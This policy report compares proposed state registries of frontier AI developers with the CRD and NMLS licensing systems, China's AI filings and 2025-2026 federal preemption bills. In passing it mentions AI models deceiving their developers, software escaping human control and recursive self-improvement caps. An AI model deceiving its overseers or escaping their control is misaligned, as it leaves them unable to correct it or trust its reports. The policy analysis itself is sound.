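California, Vermont, Texas and Oregon each keep their own list of data brokers, and two privacy groups had to compare them. State regulators have twice replaced separate registries like these with a national one, for stockbrokers starting in 1981 and for people who arrange mortgages starting in 2008. In both cases each state kept its power to refuse an applicant.

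### One record for every stockbroker

A stockbroker with customers in twelve states generally has to register in all twelve, which used to require separate paperwork for each. In 1981, according to NASAA's *CRD & IARD*, NASAA and the brokers' own regulatory body moved the paperwork into a single computer system, the Central Registration Depository (CRD). That body, now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes rules for brokerage firms and disciplines them under the SEC's supervision.

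Suppose a broker joins a firm in Topeka and wants customers in Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska.

1. Her firm fills in one form, the U4, with her employment history, any criminal record and any serious customer complaints, and selects the three states.
2. The firm pays one bill. FINRA's *Schedule of Registration and Exam Fees* puts FINRA's own charge at $125, and FINRA's *SRO/Jurisdiction Fee and Setting Schedule* (2025) lists $30 for Kansas, $50 for Missouri and $40 for Nebraska. That makes $245 before exams and fingerprints, and FINRA passes the states' share on to them.
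3. The system checks for anything missing, such as an exam result.
4. If she has nothing to disclose, all three states let the system approve her automatically. If she reports a complaint, FINRA staff examine it and can ask the firm for more. Once FINRA approves her, her application joins a queue in each state.
5. An official in each state decides. The choices, which FINRA's *Web CRD and IARD Filing Process* (2018) sets out for state staff, include approval, approval with restrictions, and denial.

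In March 2025, 44 states let the system approve clean applications. Ohio reviewed every applicant by hand, and the other five states did so only for their own residents.

A broker who changes firms and has something new to report can get a temporary registration, which becomes permanent after 30 days unless a state steps in. CRD therefore treats a state's inaction as consent, at least for brokers the state has already approved once. Under the old system for share offerings, a slow state could keep a company out by doing nothing. Montana's regulators, for example, stopped answering Obie Media's letters.

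The system took years to reach its present form. Until February 1989, firms had to send changes in their own registration to each state. One amendment then began to serve every participating state, according to *State Participation in CRD Form BD and BDW Processing*, from NASD, as FINRA was then called. States could choose whether to join this part of the system and what to charge. NASD's *For Your Information (March)* lists late changes: Arkansas withdrew, Delaware cut its fee from $150 to $10, and Wisconsin raised its fee from $300 to $400. Arkansas has since rejoined.

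Firms pay for the system. In 2026 FINRA charges a yearly processing fee of $70 for a broker registered with up to five regulators, $95 for one with six to twenty, and $125 for one with more than forty. FINRA counts as one of the regulators, so going from five states to fifty raises the fee for a broker by $30, from $95 to $125, though each state also charges its own fee. At the end of 2025 FINRA had 639,723 registered brokers in 3,184 firms (Sokobin 2026, *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*).

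### Who may delete a shared record?

CRD's worst long-running dispute is over removing customer complaints. Firms must report a qualifying complaint even if they think it is false, and the public can read it on a free website. A broker can ask arbitrators to order its removal, which a court must then confirm. FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information* (2022) describes this as a remedy meant for extraordinary cases. Yet between 2016 and 2021, arbitrators granted 78 percent of requests (5,443 of 6,997), counting both the requests they decided and any others that were part of customer cases they decided.

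State regulators objected. NASAA (2018) described the licensing information as "jointly owned" and pointed out that state law almost always requires officials to keep whatever an applicant files. It also thought regulators, not arbitrators, should decide whether a complaint was still useful to them.

Only 0.8 percent of brokers registered in those years had ever removed a dispute from the record. But that is about a tenth of those who had one to remove, and a regulator looking for repeat offenders cares mostly about that group. States that share a record need to settle in advance who can change it, and AI companies would surely contest an entry recording that one of their models had deceived them.

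### Mortgages: the states built it, then Congress required it

In 2003 state regulators noticed that mortgage loan originators, who take borrowers' applications and arrange loans, could cheat customers in one state and then set up in another. They decided to copy the securities industry's system, according to Cooper's *NMLS At 15 Years*. They spent three years agreeing on common application forms before they built any software.

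The Nationwide Mortgage Licensing System (NMLS) opened on January 2, 2008, with seven states. The SAFE Act, which became law on July 30, required every mortgage originator to get a state licence or a federal registration through the system. States had a year to adopt a licensing law that met the Act's standard, or two years if their legislature met only every other year.

The act also gave the federal government two ways to pressure the states. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now has these powers, can license originators itself in a state that falls short. Under CFPB's *§ 1008.201 Scope of this subpart*, it can also set up a replacement registry if NMLS stops doing its job. So Congress made the registry compulsory but let the states keep it.

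An originator takes 20 hours of classes, passes a national test, and submits fingerprints and a credit report. Candidates passed only 47 percent of the 39,089 tests they took in 2025. The application then goes to the state, because NMLS "does not grant or deny licenses", according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state regulators' association that owns the system. In 2025 Virginia received 5,850 applications and approved 5,286. Not all the rest were refused, since some applicants withdrew or were still waiting at the end of the year.

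NMLS also charges its users. Renewing a licence costs $35 a year for an individual and $120 for a company, and states add their own fees. In its yearly report on the system, the Virginia Bureau of Financial Institutions (2026) reported that the CSBS subsidiary running it made $15.1 million in 2025. The processing fees did not change between 2008 and March 2025. NMLS now serves 67 state and territorial regulators, more than 550,000 people and 34,700 state-licensed companies.

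All fifty states use NMLS for mortgages. It is hard to say how many would have joined without the SAFE Act, but CRD's history suggests that states would have joined more slowly, since some still stayed out of part of CRD eight years after it opened.

### Sharing facts before sharing decisions

Most states joined the coordinated reviews of share offerings, but hardly any companies used them. CRD and NMLS had similar members and became standard. The main difference is what the states had to agree on.

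A broker's employment history is the same in Ohio as in Texas, so officials in both states can share it without agreeing about what it means. States don't all agree on what makes a share price fair, so each coordinated review of an offering had to reconcile different laws, and an objecting state could still hold out. CRD and NMLS pooled records of identity and history and left each state to make its own judgments.

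The volume of filings also helped. Tens of thousands of people become brokers every year, others change jobs, and everyone renews, so the cost of the software is spread over a very large number of filings. A small company, by contrast, might sell shares to the public only once.

Mortgage regulators eventually began to share judgments. Several states can now examine a company together, and a state that did not take part can accept the result. CSBS reports that repeat examinations fell from more than 40 percent of all exams to 5 percent among money transmitters and similar firms operating in forty or more states. Thirty-one states have also agreed to standardise the licensing of new firms of this kind. Cooper credits the success of the shared registry with inspiring this wider cooperation. That account comes from the organisation that runs the registry, but the order of events supports it.

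### Splitting authority by size

Two levels of government can share one registry, as they do for investment advisers, who manage money or recommend investments for a fee. Large advisers register with the SEC and smaller ones with their states. The 1996 act that created covered securities set the dividing line at $25 million of clients' money. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised it to $100 million for most advisers, which moved mid-sized firms to the states, as the SEC's *Transition of Mid-Sized Investment Advisers from Federal to State Registration* explained.

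Advisers of every size file through a sister system to CRD that NASAA and the SEC developed together. It holds the records of nearly 31,000 advisory firms. An adviser whose assets grow past the threshold for SEC registration changes regulators but keeps filing through the same system. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Mid-Sized Advisers*, a mid-sized adviser must register with the SEC if its home state doesn't require it to register there. An adviser already registered with the SEC doesn't have to withdraw until its assets fall below $90 million.

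In April 2025, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda said the agency was reconsidering the dollar figure and counted 8,956 advisers with between $100 million and $1 billion in assets, according to InvestmentNews' *State-registered RIAs' assets top $360B as firm count slips, NASAA says*. A later law-firm article, *Could Thousands of Investment Advisers Be Forced Back to State Registration?*, found no formal proposal to change the figure.

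Under this split, a federal AI regulator would take the companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which bear the heavy duties in the frontier-model laws. The states would be left with start-ups, which they have mostly chosen not to burden. Congress could more sensibly divide the work by task, with a federal office testing models and the states keeping the register and prosecuting false statements. The cushion would still be useful, because without it a developer whose revenue hovers around $500 million could drop off New York's list one year and return the next.

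### A federal registry instead

The federal government could also build its own registry and ignore the states' lists. It briefly had something close to one for AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), notes that state legislators borrowed the idea of a computing threshold from the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement.

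A registry created by statute would be more durable, but state regulators tend to resist federal systems that duplicate their own. The CFPB created its own registry of nonbank financial companies under court or agency orders, and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors lists the reversal of that registry among the year's successes.

### China's provincial filings

China takes filings for AI services in the provinces and keeps one national list. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services offered to the public, so a company that uses a model only for its own research doesn't have to file. A provider must file if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The process works like this:

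1. The company tests its own model. The technical standard that regulators used in 2024 called for at least 2,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to 90 percent of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a list of ordinary ones.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, with details of its training data and a list of blocked keywords.
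3. Provincial staff review the papers, usually test the model themselves, and pass the application to Beijing.
4. The national office issues a filing number, and the company displays it.

If a company builds an app on a model that already has a number, it goes through a lighter registration with the province. By the end of 2024, the regulator had listed 302 filed services and 105 registered apps. Filed services had reached 346 by March 31, 2025, an increase of about 15 a month.

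The Chinese name for this procedure means "filing", but it is much closer to merit review, because officials judge the model's answers, including those on politics, before the public can use it. The procedure is also uniform, because the provincial offices take in filings for a national agency and apply rules written in Beijing, whereas Kansas and New York answer to their own voters. The lighter track for apps would be useful in the United States because it keeps a business from repeating tests that the maker of its model has already done.

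### Proposals for an American model registry

In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained their large models and what those models could do. They saw this as a basic step to take before deciding on stricter rules, since officials can't regulate models they know nothing about.

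*AI Model Registries* (2024), by Hadfield and three co-authors, sets out a fuller design. The registry would record a model's architecture and size, and the computing power and data used to build it. Regulators would enforce registration mainly by requiring other businesses to use only registered models, with fines as a second resort. That is a clever way to deal with a foreign laboratory that posts its weights online, because regulators can reach the businesses running the model even if they can't reach the laboratory. It would also turn a modest filing into something like a licence, since an unregistered model would lose most of its commercial users.

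In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, also writing for Carnegie, argued for rules that apply to the company rather than to each model, which is how New York's disclosure statement works. In 2026 Hadfield proposed registering AI agents too, so that people could identify which agent they were dealing with. CSIS doesn't propose a registry, but it thinks a federal law could build on what the state laws have in common, since legislatures have already discarded the versions that could not pass.

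The federal government has so far chosen voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 the White House created a framework under which companies can give officials access to a model before its release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Officials may learn far more about a model this way than they would from any state filing. But companies can decline to take part, and the arrangements don't give the public a list of models.

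### What a shared state filing would contain

The table builds on New York's disclosure statement, which is the natural base because Illinois has already copied it. The last column lists what officials would need before they could use each part.

| Part | Contents | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Business names, offices, main owners, three contacts | New York and Illinois agree on one form |
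| Documents | Links to the framework, each transparency report and the Illinois audit | A rule in each state |
| Models | Name, release date, whether the weights are public, which earlier model it modifies | A rule in New York and probably in Illinois |
| Confidential reports | One mailbox for incident reports and internal-use summaries | Each agency adopts the same mailbox |
| Official history | Penalties, court judgments and settlements, entered by officials | An agreement among the states |

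The list of models is the most valuable addition. No state has one now, and officials reading an incident report would want to know immediately which other products use the same underlying model. The official history would let Illinois see what New York had already found about a developer, as CRD does for brokers. Officials should enter this history themselves, because a company would play down its own penalties.

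New York could do most of this without a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services sets the form of the statement, has to create the reporting mechanism, and may pass incident reports to other government bodies. The department could therefore tell developers to use a shared mailbox and send copies to the other states.

Renewal is easy to align, because a yearly filing would satisfy both New York and Illinois. The shared system could collect each state's charges on one bill, as FINRA does with state fees.

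States could also get to a single report by using the clauses that let them accept equivalent federal incident reports, though Illinois would do so only if the federal rule also required outside audits. These clauses cover only federal standards, so Illinois can't use its clause to accept a report filed in New York in place of its own. There is currently no federal standard to designate, because giving officials early access to a model is not a rule on reporting incidents.

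### What stands in the way

The state agencies that handle AI are poorly matched for running a shared registry. Securities and mortgage regulators each had a national association, with staff and decades of meetings behind it, that could own a system. New York's AI office is part of a financial regulator that already belongs to CSBS, but California and Illinois send their reports to emergency-management agencies, which have no such link to CSBS. NMLS already handles 98 kinds of financial business and could probably add another, but it would be an odd place to file reports about weapons and software that escapes human control.

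California is the larger obstacle. Its law doesn't require a disclosure statement or give its agency New York's broad power to write rules. California could join the mailbox fairly easily, but its legislature would probably have to act before the state could require developers to file the rest. A registry without California's legal backing would still cover the state's big developers, since they sell in New York.

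The companies also have little reason to ask for a shared filing system. Perhaps ten will file, and by the earlier rough estimate, paperwork in three states might cost each of them about $480,000 a year. A shared form would save only part of that. If the system cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, ten companies would pay $200,000 each, which could cancel the saving. The states should start with a common form and a secure mailbox, and leave the database until more of them have laws. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and each new state would raise the cost of separate filings while leaving the cost of a shared one about the same.

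The states would need to agree on confidentiality rules before sharing any incident reports. A state that joins later might have a weaker exemption from public records requests than the first three, and developers would object to sending secrets there. The states would also need to avoid adding their own questions, because the SCOR form lost much of its value when states did that.

The mortgage regulators had support in Congress within seven months of opening their system. In contrast, the executive branch has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, so a state legislature is unlikely to pay for a shared registry that may lose its legal basis the following year.

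## Will Congress override state AI registration?

Congress has not overridden any state's AI filing requirement, and the newest federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place. By contrast, the main federal proposals from mid-2025 until September 2026 all aimed to weaken or end state laws on frontier models. Some would have blocked New York's disclosure requirement before any company had filed a statement.

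### Attempts that set no federal rules

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The original provision included no federal rules to replace the state laws (Fu and Phillips-Robins 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). No state had a frontier-model law yet, but under the provision, a state that later passed a registration law could not have enforced it until 2035.

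The ban was part of a budget bill, and the Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that don't really concern the budget out of such bills. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around the rule by making the ban a condition of federal broadband money. Under that version, New York could have kept a register of AI developers if it gave up the money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the whole provision.

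The original ban also had a legal weakness, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't forbid states to legislate in a field unless it regulates private companies there itself. Meanwhile, states kept legislating. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan that July and found that all three would require major developers to publish their safety protocols. The California and New York bills became law.

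President Trump's December 2025 order left state filing duties in force, since an order to federal agencies can't repeal a state statute. The order relied heavily on the Justice Department's task force, which hasn't yet challenged a frontier-model law.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework with seven priorities, ranging from protecting children to preempting "cumbersome" state AI laws, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Only an act of Congress could give the word "cumbersome" legal effect. A form that asks for a company's name, offices and owners is hardly cumbersome, but a developer could reasonably call Illinois's yearly audit cumbersome.

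### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined federal duties with a limit on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws about how people use or deploy one. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the text from Obernolte's office, calls this "federalization". A document from Trahan's office applied the same word to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

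New York's disclosure statement fell on both sides of that line, because the state requires it from companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. New York could have argued that it could still require the statement from any company that deployed a model there, but it might well have lost. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the language could displace all three frontier laws, and the sponsors plainly meant it to.

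Most of the duties in the federal draft came from state law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish frameworks covering much the same topics, and the draft defined catastrophic risk similarly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found some differences. Even the lighter duties started only at $50 million in revenue. An event could count as a critical safety incident even if no one was hurt, but the definition left out models that deceive their developers. The attack on Hugging Face the following month would have been easier to classify as an incident under this draft than under SB 53.

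On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It contained the first federal registry of frontier developers, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, observed. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a system that works like this:

1. A large developer registers with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who keeps a public list.
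2. It publishes a framework, pays for a yearly outside audit and reports safety incidents. Every frontier developer, large or not, publishes a transparency report when it releases a model.
3. A very large developer also hires a federally licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.
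4. The Secretary can suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days, renewable, on a full written one. Disobeying can cost $10 million per violation per day.

The proposal would not have required anyone to get approval before a release. In the terms used for state filings, it combined an identity filing and several notice filings with an emergency power that no state has.

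The bill improved on the state laws by defining a large developer mostly by its spending. A developer qualified if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on training and earned $60 million would have had to register with the Commerce Department, while New York and Illinois would have left it off their lists. Otherwise, the drafters stayed close to the state laws. The definition of catastrophic risk in the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, closely follows SB 53, including the phrase "single incident," which the June draft had dropped.

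The July bill's limit on the states was narrower, but its effect on existing laws was unclear. It barred "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency on catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. "New" suggests that existing laws would stand, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, described it as overriding new state laws. But the sponsors' summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the clause was aimed at.

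The disclosure statement had a fair chance of surviving even on the broader reading, because a list of offices and owners contains no information about catastrophic risk. If it had survived, New York would have kept its register but could not have made it more useful by adding questions about a model's abilities or test results, because those questions would have been barred.

State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. The 1996 securities act likewise left states with copies of federal filings and the power to prosecute.

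### The Senate draft

In September, senators were working on a bill that went further both in regulating developers and in overriding state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would have required developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block the release of certain models, subject to a challenge in federal court.

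The senators published no text, so it isn't clear whether a state could have kept asking for a name and address. Dozens of AI bills were before Congress at the time (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By October 9, a deal on the Senate bill looked far off. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would rush a bill through between losing the November election and giving up their seats.

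### What changed by December

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the next House and 56 to 44 in the next Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres mattered a lot to them.

Sixteen days after the election, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that sets a federal minimum. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

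Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and note that none preempts stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows how each federal proposal would have treated a state filing duty.

| Proposal | What it asks of developers | Effect on state filings |
|---|---|---|
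| Moratorium (2025) | Nothing | No enforcement for ten years, or no broadband money |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Left to Congress | Preemption of "cumbersome" laws |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Published frameworks, outside audits | Three-year bar |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Registration, frameworks, outside audits | Bar on most; disclosure statement may survive |
| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care; government can block a release | Override, with no published text |
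| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | Tests by independent verifiers, no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act (December) | Government testers inside companies, federal safety standards | Stronger state laws stand |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Approval before each release | Stronger state laws stand |

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, bringing something like merit review to AI at the federal level. The SAFE AI Act comes close, since models would have to meet government standards and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of an unacceptably dangerous one. It would also let federal officials limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. Its basic documents are still the ones the states chose. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, lists safety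 frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency.

New York's and Illinois's lists would very probably survive all three bills. A company can file its name with both the federal and state governments without breaking either's law, so courts would have no conflict to resolve. It would register with the Commerce Department, if the final law included a registry, and with each state that required it, as securities issuers could have to do with federal and state regulators after 1933.

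Opposition to preemption was already strong before the election, though the election is the obvious explanation for the change. Roll Call reported in June that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safety rules, was running advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position. Some Republicans disliked preemption too. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Maloy praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for Utah to write its own safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face and the whistleblowers who came forward over the summer also made it harder to argue for fewer rules.

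### What the White House already does

While Congress has been drafting legislation, the executive branch has started something close to release approval without a statute. In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials its plans and what the models could do. Officials asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" in a public post. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

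The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the episode as formalising government approval for public releases. Hashim and colleagues likewise say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration does now. Companies seem to treat the government's view as decisive. But Congress has passed no law that makes a developer wait, and officials have no published standard that a refused company could use to challenge them in court.

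The White House has since added the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. No federal statute requires such an auditor, so a company that missed the deadline would not owe a fine under any frontier AI law, but it might still worry about losing government contracts or facing new export controls. Most companies will probably comply, because refusing a White House request would hurt them more than hiring an auditor.

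These arrangements don't make state filings redundant. Federal officials have no duty to share what they learn with states or the public. A president can also end the arrangements in a day, as Trump did with President Biden's reporting rule, while a state law lasts until legislators repeal it or a court strikes it down.

The federal request overlaps with state law mainly on audits. A developer that hires an auditor this month could use the same firm for its first Illinois audit in 2028, if the firm met the state's independence rules.

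### Three conditions for preemption

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress treated earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food. They found that Congress rarely displaces state law without putting a federal rule in its place. It tends to act when state rules have begun to conflict and the industry fears additional state rules more than any single federal one. In September 2025 they thought AI met these conditions only in part.

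When Congress overrode state securities registration in 1996, it had a federal replacement for exchange-listed shares and mutual funds, which the SEC already reviewed. For private offerings under Rule 506, the replacement was mainly a short form and the law against fraud, so a replacement doesn't have to be as strict as the state rules it displaces. No federal statute yet provides a replacement for state AI registration. The June, July and September proposals would each have provided one, which is a large part of why they were more serious than the 2025 moratorium.

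**Conflicting state rules.** In 1996, states still used different merit review formulas, so an issuer could satisfy one state and fail in the next. The three frontier-model laws, by contrast, are near copies of one another, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, on publishing safety frameworks. When Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote, Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems was the best candidate for an outlier, but Colorado has since repealed it.

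California may soon create a real conflict between state rules. On November 18 it released a report, commissioned by Governor Newsom, recommending that the state have the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work on the recommendations with legislators from January. If two states set different caps on the same research programme, a developer would have to follow the stricter one everywhere.

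One state's law can be enough to make Congress act. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that overrode it. But about half the states were considering similar labels, and experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no extra risk. Few members of the incoming Congress are likely to think a cap on self-improving AI is as pointless as those labels.

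The securities industry had asked for a national system since 1983. Carmakers in the 1960s accepted federal emission limits only after New York and Pennsylvania began to consider copying California. AI companies and trade groups also say they want one national rule, but whether they would prefer it to state rules depends on what it requires. The MONITOR Act could delay a model's release, which would cost a developer far more than paperwork in three states, so developers should prefer the state forms.

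The December bills would impose the strictest federal rules proposed so far and leave state rules in place. The June and September drafts offered the usual bargain, in which companies accept federal regulation to escape state regulation, and the industry may well try to revive that bargain if California acts.

Congress removed a large part of state securities registration in 1996, when the system was 85 years old. That doesn't fit another part of the Carnegie account, in which Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress is most likely to step in after state laws start to conflict but before they become entrenched. Congress did it by leaving the states some of the work and much of the fee income, so entrenchment seems to affect what the states keep as well as whether Congress acts.

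### One national rule or a federal minimum?

Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan argued for a single standard in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They said it would extend the core protections to every American, including people in the 47 states with no frontier-model law, and give developers clear rules. State attorneys general could help enforce it. In their July announcement, Obernolte's office said the aim was "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". Trahan's office also argued that the federal government could run transparency and auditing standards better than the states.

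Food labelling is a good precedent for a federal override. In the late 1980s, food companies faced a growing number of state labelling bills and asked Congress for one national label. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change, and the first Bush administration, initially sceptical, came to support the law.

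Opponents reply that a federal rule on AI would be weak or quickly out of date, and would then hold back the only governments willing to act. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman, said that the June draft turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. In a September 16 letter, ARI, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a strong federal minimum that states could exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

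Some critics supported most of the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law. AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, wanted Congress to keep the state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to reactions collected by Capitol Releases.

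AVERI's condition deserves more attention than it got. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If a bill with the same delay passed in March 2027 and overrode state law immediately, New York's and Illinois's filings would stop then, but their federal equivalents would not start until September 2028. Illinois's first audits, due in 2028, might never happen. In 1996, Congress avoided this problem for sales to qualified purchasers by delaying the override until the SEC defined "qualified purchaser."

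Supporters of an override are right that nobody gains when a company reports the same incident to four governments in four formats. Congress could fix that without overriding state laws by creating one federal report and asking states to accept it, which all three frontier laws already allow in some form. The case for an override is stronger for rules that change the model itself, because the strictest state's limit on training would in practice apply nationwide.

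### The votes

Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. New York and Illinois start requiring their disclosure statements on January 1. To override the states in time to stop the first filings, both chambers would have to agree on a text within four weeks, and the Senate negotiators hadn't published one by October.

After that, neither side can easily pass a bill. Democratic leaders would have to schedule any bill that overrode the states, weeks after their members started competing to protect state laws. A bill that kept the state laws would need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, including at least four Republicans. It would also need the signature of a president who asked Congress to preempt state laws in his own framework. To pass it over a veto, Democrats would have to find 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. If nothing passes,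 developers will keep filing with the states.

A compromise would probably look like the July bill with stricter federal standards. Congress would require tests that Democrats consider serious and, in exchange, ban separate state rules about audits and incident reports. Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte.

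## Where does the comparison with securities fail?

Shares and AI models differ in ways that should change expectations for state registration. Some differences make registration easier for a state than it was for Kansas in 1911. Others make a state's refusal to register a model nearly useless, or give the federal government reasons to take over that it never had with shares.

### A handful of companies

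Companies made about a thousand offerings a month under Rule 506 alone, more than any state office could have read. By contrast, the heavier duties in the frontier-model laws probably fall on six to ten companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing goes into AI, tracks five leading developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), including SpaceXAI but not Microsoft.

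The Brookings page is also wrong that no model had yet reached the computing threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first to pass it. New York's list of registered companies should soon give a definite count. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on November 10 and that large developers have until January 1 to register.

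In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80 across its scenarios. It counts a base model and the versions that developers make by training it further as one model. If eight companies made all 30, they would average fewer than four each, and one official could read every transparency report. By 2030 Epoch AI expects more than 200. Legislators will then have to raise the threshold or monitor many companies that are nowhere near the frontier.

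For now, one state can watch the whole industry, so registration should work better for AI than it did for shares.

The small number also changes the politics. The securities issuers with the best lobbyists were mostly exempt from state registration, while the companies with heavy duties under the AI laws can all afford lobbyists. If a state requires much more than paperwork, I expect these companies to lobby Congress sooner than the securities industry did.

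### A model released in 49 states

Suppose Illinois could refuse to register a model, which no state can do today. Its officials refuse one because it is too good at breaking into hospital computers, and the developer releases it in the other 49 states.

Illinois has about 4 percent of the country's people. Assume that, without the refusal, American criminals would use the model to attack 100 hospitals in a year, and that both the criminals and the hospitals are distributed like the population. Illinois criminals would launch four of those attacks, and they would choose targets all over the country. If the refusal stops all four, the result looks like this:

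| Attacks in a year | Illinois allows the model | Illinois refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| On Illinois hospitals | 4 | 3.84 |
| On hospitals in other states | 96 | 92.16 |

By refusing to register the model, Illinois has prevented four attacks, but on average only 0.16 of them would have hit Illinois. The refusal has also stopped Illinois hospitals from using the model to find their security holes. If that use would have prevented even one attack in five years, the refusal has left Illinois worse off. The estimate of four prevented attacks also assumes that no Illinois criminal borrows an account from someone in another state.

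If Illinois refuses a bad stock that would have cost its residents $10 million, they keep most of that money because most of them never buy the stock, even if the other 49 states allow the sale. Whatever the results of merit review, a state that used it was at least protecting its own residents.

Fu and Phillips-Robins describe an economic theory that the most local government able to manage a problem should handle it, provided that government bears the full effects of its policy. A state regulating shares comes fairly close to meeting that condition. But a state that refuses an AI model bears the whole loss of doing without it and gets only about 4 percent of the safety benefit, so even a careful state would refuse models less often than would be best for the country.

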